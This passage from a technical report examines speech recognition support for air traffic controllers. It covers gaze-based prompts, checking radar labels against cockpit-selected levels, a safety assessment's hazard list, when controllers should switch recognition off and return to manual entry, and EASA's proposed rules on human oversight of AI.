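A controller can look at a label without reading the new value. The tracker was accurate to roughly a centimetre, enough to identify the label but not the cell within it. A controller who looked at DLH27V to read its speed would therefore also have confirmed a new flight level. Even with a more accurate tracker, a controller could look straight at 220 and misread it as 200.

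### The work that prompts add

The two participants rated their workload higher with the eye tracker than with clicking. Their average rating rose from 4 to 7 on the ten-point Bedford scale and from 35 to 51 out of 100 on NASA-TLX. Two people are too few to establish a difference, and a display delay of about a second affected the trial. But their comments give plausible reasons for the increase.

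The controllers found it somewhat tiring to move their eyes to a label and hold them there. When they gave several commands in quick succession, too many green frames appeared at once. A frame normally suggests that something needs attention, but these stayed on the screen after the controller had already looked. Clicking had made the controllers feel that the check was finished, whereas with the eye tracker they had to wait for the value to change colour. They also pointed out that a new entry can appear while the crew is reading back the instruction, and that either the entry or the readback could contain a mistake.

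Ohneiser and colleagues consider removing the green frame once the controller looks away. Both participants wanted fewer warning colours, and one wanted to keep the accept and reject buttons as an alternative.

Controllers might also get too many prompts. A supported run in Vienna had about 250 displayed entries, of which six or seven were wrong. If controllers left a fifth of all entries unread for five seconds and the system prompted them each time, they would get about 50 prompts in 35 minutes. If wrong entries were no more likely to be unread than correct ones, only one or two of those prompts would be for a wrong entry. Controllers might soon glance at the frame only to make it go away.

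Controllers are more likely to miss a wrong entry when the software confuses two callsigns, because the false value appears beside an aircraft they have no reason to look at. Gaze detection seems best suited to this kind of error. A display could therefore save its stronger prompts for entries beside an aircraft that the controller has not looked at since the transmission began.

Prompts may work better for events that always need action. Ohneiser describes a trial in which five Hungarian controllers received visual cues for conflict alerts and for flights due to move to another controller. First a rectangle appeared around the label, then a translucent circle around the aircraft's symbol, and finally a glow. Each cue disappeared as soon as the controller looked. The controllers reported less workload and better awareness with the cues than without them. These are again self-ratings from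 a small group, and the cues did not concern speech recognition.

Ohneiser also recommends that the system consider where the controller is likely to look next. If the controller is checking the labels one by one and will soon reach the right one, it may be better for the system to wait. According to Ohneiser, eye tracking and attention guidance still need to progress beyond technology readiness level 4 (laboratory testing).

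### Comparing the label with the cockpit

Eye tracking cannot find a missing entry, because the label contains nothing new to look at, but data from the aircraft can help. The crew normally sets a new level on the autopilot's control panel, and many airliners transmit this selected altitude to the ground. Some also transmit the selected heading. Software can compare these values with the label and highlight any difference.

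If DLH27V's label shows 220 but its crew has selected 200, the mismatch shows that the label is wrong. There is also a mismatch if the software missed the command and the label still shows an old clearance to 240. A confused callsign can produce two mismatches. If the controller clears DLH446 to 120 and the software writes 120 in the label of DLH457, neither aircraft's label matches its selected level once the crew of DLH446 selects 120.

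The comparison does not depend on the controller's memory or gaze, and the software does not need to prompt the controller when the values agree. But crews need time to set a new value, so the software has to wait before it warns. The values can also differ during normal operations. On final approach, for example, crews often select the altitude they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing. The comparison also cannot detect a missing frequency change, and neither can a tool that monitors the aircraft's path.

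A mismatch also does not show where the mistake occurred. The label may correctly show the 200 that the controller said, while the crew misheard and selected 220. This is the more dangerous case, because the aircraft will fly to the wrong level. If most warnings come from recognition errors, controllers may get used to changing the label to match the cockpit. When the crew is wrong, this would hide the mistake and remove the warning that could have prevented a conflict. The display should show both values and let the controller replay or read the spoken instruction before changing either.

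The Vienna researchers report no test of how well such a comparison would work with speech recognition. Researchers could start testing this without new simulations if they have recordings of the labels and the levels that the simulation pilots entered. They could measure how many recognition errors the comparison would have found, how quickly, and how many needless warnings it would have given. They would need new trials to find out whether controllers respond to a warning by checking what they said.

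## When should recognition be switched off, and what does switching off require?

A controller can correct a single wrong entry and keep working, but if the software keeps failing, checking and correcting its output may take longer than entering every command by hand. The controller then needs a way to turn it off. The 2023 safety assessment by Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues covers what could go wrong and what the interface should offer in response, and it includes an off switch among its requirements.

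### Four uses and eight hazards

The assessment covers four uses of speech recognition:

- highlighting an aircraft when its crew calls
- highlighting an aircraft when the controller addresses it
- listing the controller's commands in a separate window
- pre-filling the radar label.

For each use, the team drew a diagram of the steps between the radio call and the display. They went through it with operational experts to find failures that could lead to an unsafe situation, and ended up with eight hazards. The workshop with three controllers then considered how each hazard would affect the controller's work:

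1. The output is late. The controller may keep watching one flight until its entry appears and pay less attention to the others.
2. No highlight appears when a crew calls. The controller has to search the screen for the aircraft, as today.
3. No highlight appears when the controller speaks. This hardly matters, because the controller is already attending to the aircraft.
4. The wrong aircraft lights up when a crew calls. The controller may give the clearance to that aircraft instead of the one that called.
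5. The wrong aircraft lights up when the controller speaks. The workshop again expected little effect.
6. The software misses a command. The controller has to enter it by hand.
7. The software gets a command wrong. The controller has to notice and change it, and in some systems also has to change the route stored in the flight plan.
8. The command appears in the wrong aircraft's label. The controller has to reject it there and enter it in the right label, or repeat the instruction.

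European safety assessments sort hazards into five classes of severity. The limit is once in a billion flight hours for accidents, once in a million for serious incidents, once in 100,000 for major incidents and once in a thousand for significant incidents. The fifth class, "no immediate effect on safety", has no limit, and the workshop placed all eight hazards in it.

This rating is least convincing for the case where the system highlights the wrong aircraft when a crew calls, because the controller can then give a clearance by radio to the wrong crew, who will follow it. The workshop considered this much like entering a clearance in the wrong label, a mistake controllers already make, but that mistake does not change what an aircraft does.

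The assessment relies on two safeguards here, the crew's readback and the planning controller, who works beside the controller on the radio. The crew that called would probably also call again if it got no answer. However, there is not always a separate planning controller. In the Madrid trial, one person did both jobs, as is common at night. Monitoring aids would not help much either, because the aircraft's actions would match its label.

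Neither of the two simulations used for the assessment tested this hazard. In Madrid the software never highlighted a wrong aircraft, and in Vienna it did not process the crews' speech. The rating therefore depends on the judgement of the people at the workshop.

### Which features each hazard calls for

The assessment contains two lists of countermeasures. The workshop's list describes what a controller can do after a failure. The design list comes from a later analysis, in which the team traced each hazard back to its causes. The table shows which list mentions each of the four main features.

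| Hazard | Manual correction | Reject button | Visible type and value | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late output | – | – | – | Both |
| No highlight, crew speaking | – | – | – | – |
| No highlight, controller speaking | – | – | – | – |
| Wrong highlight, crew speaking | – | – | – | Workshop |
| Wrong highlight, controller speaking | – | – | – | – |
| Missed command | Both | – | Design | Both |
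| Wrong command | Both | Design | – | Both |
| Command in the wrong label | Workshop | Workshop | – | – |

In both lists, the main remedy for wrong highlights is to hide callsigns with a low confidence score. The workshop also suggested showing doubtful callsigns in a different colour.

Some of the blanks look like oversights. The design list mentions visible types and values under missed commands, but they are more useful for spotting a wrong command. Neither list mentions the off switch for a command in the wrong label, although Kleinert and colleagues ranked that failure as the most disruptive. Once the switch exists, a controller can use it after any kind of failure, so this omission does not affect the design. But if instructors taught only the listed cases, controllers might put up with repeated callsign errors for longer than they should.

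### Did the prototypes meet the numerical limits?

The table compares the assessment's numerical requirements with the results of the two simulations. For Vienna, the figures in brackets cover only the commands that belong in a radar label.

| Requirement | Vienna | Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| More than 85% of controllers' commands recognised | 92.1% (92.5%) | 60% |
| Less than 2.5% of controllers' commands wrong | 2.8% (2.4%) | No figure |
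| More than 75% of crews' commands recognised and less than 5% wrong | No test | No test |
| Output within two seconds of the end of the transmission for 99.9% of transmissions | Controllers' rating: 8.5 out of 10 | Up to 3.0 s for some callsigns |

There is also a stricter time limit of one second for the callsign.

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues conclude that the system exceeded the requirements for accuracy and speed. The label commands in Vienna did meet the accuracy requirements, but the error rate was only just within its limit. If errors are independent, a measured rate of 2.4% over about 12,600 label commands is compatible with a true rate between 2.1% and 2.7%. The Madrid software fell well short of the required recognition rate, partly because it required a complete callsign. Without that condition, it would have recognised 72% of commands. The controllers had also tested it with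 longer and more complicated instructions than they would normally give.

The evidence on speed is weaker. The Vienna controllers rated the output as fast enough, but their ratings can't show whether 99.9% of it arrived within two seconds, as required. That requirement would allow at most eight late outputs in the 8,850 transmissions analysed, and a controller would hardly notice the difference between eight and eighty.

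Another requirement is that recognition rates should not differ significantly between types of command that each make up more than about 1% of all commands. Similar rates make the software easier to work with, because a controller who knows that it often misses waypoints has to treat each type differently.

### Why repeated failures are the trigger

Workshop participants expected controllers to switch the software off for missed commands, wrong commands or wrong highlights only if the failure persisted. A single error is a poor reason to switch it off, because even good software makes errors regularly. In Vienna, about one label command in 13 failed, or roughly 20 in each 35-minute run.

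A series of failures is a different matter, because it can mean that something has broken. In an invented example, the software normally fails on 7.5% of commands, but a fault raises this to 50%, as a wrong recording setting did in one of the trials with simulation pilots. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that such a fault is present. Each failure is 0.5 / 0.075 ≈ 6.7 times as likely with the fault as without it, so each one in a row multiplies the odds of a fault by 6.7:

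| Failures in a row | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 93% |

Working software also fails a few times in a row by chance. At the pace of the Vienna runs, it would fail three times in a row about once every five hours, and four times in a row about once every 70 hours. A controller who switched off recognition after three failures would be switching off working software every few shifts.

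The calculation assumes independent failures, but a misheard callsign can spoil all the commands in one transmission, so counting failed transmissions is safer than counting failed commands. Controllers will not keep a count while they work, but the software could record how often they reject an entry or make one by hand, and suggest switching recognition off when the number is unusually high. This would miss some faults, because the Vienna controllers left about half of the failures uncorrected.

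Software can also fail at a constant rate that is too high. With the invented timings from the comparison of menus and pens, and with 5% of commands wrong, speech recognition stops saving time when the recognition rate falls below 44% for a controller who uses a menu, or below 88% for one who uses an electronic pen. The required rate of 85% is therefore more than enough for the menu user but slightly too low for the pen user.

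Judging the software only by the time it saves would keep it on for too long. If it recognised only half of the commands, a controller using menus would still save a little time, but would have to find many more errors and would overlook some of them. Entries that always come late are another reason to switch off, even if they are all correct.

### Where monitoring aids come too late

For a command in the wrong label, Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues expect monitoring aids to detect the error "soon". How soon depends on the command.

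Suppose DLH446 and DLH457 are in different parts of the sector, both descending from flight level 200 to 160. The controller clears DLH446 to 120, but the software puts the 120 in DLH457's label instead. At 1,500 feet per minute, both aircraft take two minutes and 40 seconds to reach flight level 160. Until then, each aircraft's descent is consistent with its label. After that, DLH446 continues below its labelled level, while DLH457 levels off above its own.

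During those minutes, a conflict warning based on the labels would be calculated with DLH446 stopping at 160. If another aircraft was crossing its path at 140, the warning could come late or not at all. Comparing the label with the level selected in the cockpit could reveal the mismatch much earlier.

The assessment also treats each hazard separately, but a fault can cause many failures within a few minutes. Monitoring aids might then show several mismatches at once, and the controller would have to deal with them while deciding whether to trust the next entry.

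Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that if recognised commands feed monitoring and conflict tools, the assessment may have to examine how the systems interact. A tool that takes its data from speech recognition is no longer an independent check on it.

### What the assessment left out

The assessment did not cover long-term use, and it covered the effects of background noise, accents and poor radio quality only as far as they happened to occur in the simulations. Software that worked well in a simulator could start to fail repeatedly under these conditions, so the results are weak evidence of how often controllers would need to switch it off.

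The team also did not assess how easily someone could interfere with the software from outside, and they leave that to each control centre. They did not cover the additional checks that European guidance recommends for AI either. They write that the assessment has to continue with data from live operations after the software enters service.

One requirement concerns a cause of failure that controllers could not see. Some recognisers predict which commands are likely, and normally cannot recognise a command that is missing from the predictions. If the radar or flight plan data stop arriving, the predictions become useless and the software starts to miss commands, although the microphone and the speech engine are working. Under the assessment, the predictions may leave out no more than 10% of commands, and no more than half the share that the software fails to recognise. For software that recognises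 92.5% of commands, the second limit is half of 7.5%, or 3.75%.

A loss of data is easy to detect automatically, so the display could show it at once and the controller would not have to infer it from several missing entries.

### Who decides, and what goes off

The assessment requires that the software can be "switched off and switched on when necessary". Workshop participants expected the controller to do this, which makes sense because the controller sees the failures first and knows how busy the next few minutes will be. A supervisor, unlike a single controller, can see whether the other positions have the same problem. All of them do if the list of flights is missing, for example.

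The controller should be able to turn speech recognition off at one position without asking anyone, and the supervisor could have a switch that turns it off for the whole room. Turning it back on is less urgent, and after a technical fault it could require the supervisor's agreement. Otherwise, a controller under pressure might turn it back on before anyone had repaired it.

A single switch for everything would often remove more than necessary. In the Madrid simulation, the team could enable recognition for controllers' speech, for crews' speech or for both. Different faults call for different settings:

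| Problem | What to switch off | What can stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the crews' radio signals | Highlighting when a crew calls | Everything that uses the controller's speech |
| Frequent wrong values | Pre-filling | Both kinds of highlighting |
| Frequent callsign errors in the controller's speech | Pre-filling and highlighting when the controller speaks | Highlighting when a crew calls |
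| No list of current flights | Everything | Nothing |

The highlight for the controller's own speech can draw attention to a false entry in another label. Designers should therefore not allow pre-filling while this highlight is off, unless the display shows in some other way which label has changed.

Each extra switch also gives controllers another setting to remember. If they could turn off recognition for headings but keep it for speeds, they would have to know after every transmission which entries to expect. Two settings, one for highlighting and one for pre-filling, are probably enough for a controller to handle while working. Technical staff could manage the rest.

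### Entries that are still waiting

When the controller switches recognition off, the labels may still contain proposals that nobody has accepted. If the Vienna display's ten-second timer kept running, the display would accept the output of software that the controller had just decided not to trust. If the display discarded all the proposals, it would also remove correct ones, and the controller would have to remember them.

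A third possibility is to stop the timers and leave the proposals in purple until the controller accepts or rejects them. This would add little work, because at the pace of the Vienna runs, about one label command every eight seconds, a ten-second timer leaves only 1.2 proposals waiting on average.

The software may also still be processing the last transmission when recognition is switched off. The display has to ignore any output that arrives after that, even for words spoken earlier, to protect the entries the controller is now making by hand.

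Entries that have already become valid are a larger problem, because a controller usually needs some time to notice a fault. If half of the commands fail for five minutes, about 19 values are wrong or missing. If the controller corrects half of them, nine or ten remain after the switch-off, and in the Vienna label they would look like any other entry.

To help with this, the display could mark every value the software had entered in the last few minutes, or open a list of recognised commands with their times, like the one in the Madrid trial. The controller or a colleague could then check the doubtful labels when they had time. Neither the marks nor the list would show commands the software had missed, but a recording of the radio calls would.

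### Showing that recognition is off

The workshop's participants realised that controllers used to the software will expect it to work. A controller who does not know recognition is off will therefore expect an entry after every command. At the Vienna pace, a controller who took a minute to notice the missing entries would leave seven or eight cells unfilled.

The display should therefore always show whether recognition is on, in a place where the controller already looks. Controllers might miss a small symbol in the corner of the screen, judging by the hidden fourth line in the Vienna label. The display could instead change all the labels slightly, for example by putting a different frame around the cells that the controller now has to fill.

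The controller also needs to know why no entries are appearing. Software that someone has switched off stays off until someone switches it on, but software that has lost its data may resume without warning and could make an entry at the same moment as the controller. A display that requires a click before recognition resumes would avoid this.

Controllers also take over from each other during a shift. The new controller will not have seen a colleague switch recognition on or off, so the handover briefing has to cover whether it is on and any unchecked labels.

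### Taking back the typing

In the assessment, if failures persist, the controller switches speech recognition off and continues "as in today's operations". This assumes that the controller can still work that way at that moment, with the same skill and the same amount of traffic as today.

Manual entry took up about a quarter of the controllers' time in the Vienna trial, so a controller who switched recognition off in the middle of a run would have about 15 extra seconds of work per minute. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues add that in very heavy traffic the controller and the simulation pilots occupied the radio frequency 70% of the time. If controllers made entries only when nobody was speaking, manual entry would fill about five-sixths of the silence. They can also make entries during a readback, but then they listen to it less carefully.

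The controllers managed this in the baseline runs, though they left more than twice as many errors in the labels. But they had started those runs with empty labels, planning to enter everything by hand. After a switch-off, the controller has to correct the software's last mistakes while taking over a full sector.

The problem grows if a control centre uses the time saved to give each controller more traffic. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues list higher productivity among the aims of the prototypes. DLR's *Safe use of automatic radiotelephony understanding in air traffic control* (2023), which announced the same assessment, begins with the shortage of controllers and explains that each will have more work unless airspace handles fewer flights. If a sector's traffic limit depended on speech recognition, switching recognition off would leave the controller with more flights than anyone had judged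 safe to handle by hand.

A control centre could avoid this by keeping the traffic limit at the level for manual entry. If it raises the limit, it needs a plan for failures, just as it does for a broken radar. The supervisor could split the sector between two controllers, as happened when traffic grew in one of the Madrid exercises, or hold back new flights. Both take several minutes. A planning controller could start making entries sooner, if the sector has one who can hear the radio.

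Switching recognition off also assumes that controllers are still skilled at making entries by hand. The Vienna controllers made about 380 manual entries an hour without recognition and about nine with it. After a year of working with recognition, they would probably be slower with the menus and might forget entries more often. Slides by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in November 2025 by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, list the "risk of de-skilling" among the points to examine when introducing AI. Regular sessions without recognition, in a simulator or in quiet traffic, would keep controllers in practice and show whether the manual method still works.

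### Switching between runs is not the same test

In the Vienna and Düsseldorf trials, and in the Frankfurt trial described in *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, the researchers turned recognition on or off for a whole run. The controllers therefore knew in advance whether they would have to make entries themselves. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues do not report whether anyone in Madrid switched a function on or off during a run.

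The assessment's other evidence does not fill this gap. It includes the Vienna controllers' answers to ten safety-related questions about matters such as stress, peak workload and confidence. On average, the answers favoured speech recognition, but none of the questions was about turning it off or returning to manual work.

A direct test would need only a small change to these trials. Researchers could reduce the recognition rate to 50% in the middle of a busy run without telling the controllers when. They could measure how long each controller takes to switch off recognition, how many wrong or missing values the labels contain at that point, and how many remain ten minutes later. Some runs should instead contain a harmless series of three errors, to measure how often controllers switch off unnecessarily. Comparing the minutes after the switch-off with the same traffic in a fully manual run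 would show how much the change itself disrupts the controller's work.

### What the European regulator proposes

European aviation rules made specifically for AI are still in preparation. EASA (2026) describes their state in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities held in Kuala Lumpur that September. The paper distinguishes four levels of AI:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user.
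- Level 1 supports people in gathering information or making decisions.
- Level 2 makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 works with little or no human intervention while it operates.

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues place speech recognition for controllers in Level 2A, where a person and an AI system cooperate, but the level could depend on the interface. Highlighting a callsign, which only draws attention to an aircraft, sounds more like Level 1, as does a proposal that has no effect until the controller confirms it. An entry that becomes valid by itself after ten seconds fits Level 2 better, because the system acts unless the controller intervenes.

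For human oversight, EASA asks for a "clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery", and says that just placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal situations and how the operator will detect declining performance once the system is in service.

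Controllers can override a single entry with the reject button or the whole function with the off switch. The 2023 assessment covers both controls well but has little on alerting and recovery. It does not require the display to report a fault or examine whether a controller can catch up with the entries in heavy traffic.

Two EASA documents develop these ideas. The first, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and, according to EASA's summary, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 of that law, on human oversight, includes the ability to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or a similar procedure. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the notice was the first of two stages and that the second, with rules for each area of aviation,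 was due in 2026.

The second document is a new version of EASA's concept paper on AI, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the paper's opening chapters, reports that with a Level 2 system the human keeps full control and can override the system at any moment. The post also notes that the concept paper is not binding.

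In September 2026 EASA still described both documents as proposals, so neither required a control centre to install an off switch. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that same month that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation. Air traffic control is likely to be one of them, since EASA's plan for the new rules lists the regulations on air traffic services, their ground equipment and controllers' licences among those concerned.

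If the final rules keep the point about recovery, a control centre seeking approval will need a working switch and evidence that its controllers can return to manual entry at the traffic levels they actually handle. Keeping the recogniser running in the background after a switch-off, as in the baseline runs of the Braunschweig tower trial, would help meet the requirement to monitor performance. Technical staff could compare the hidden output with the controller's manual entries before anyone turns the function back on.
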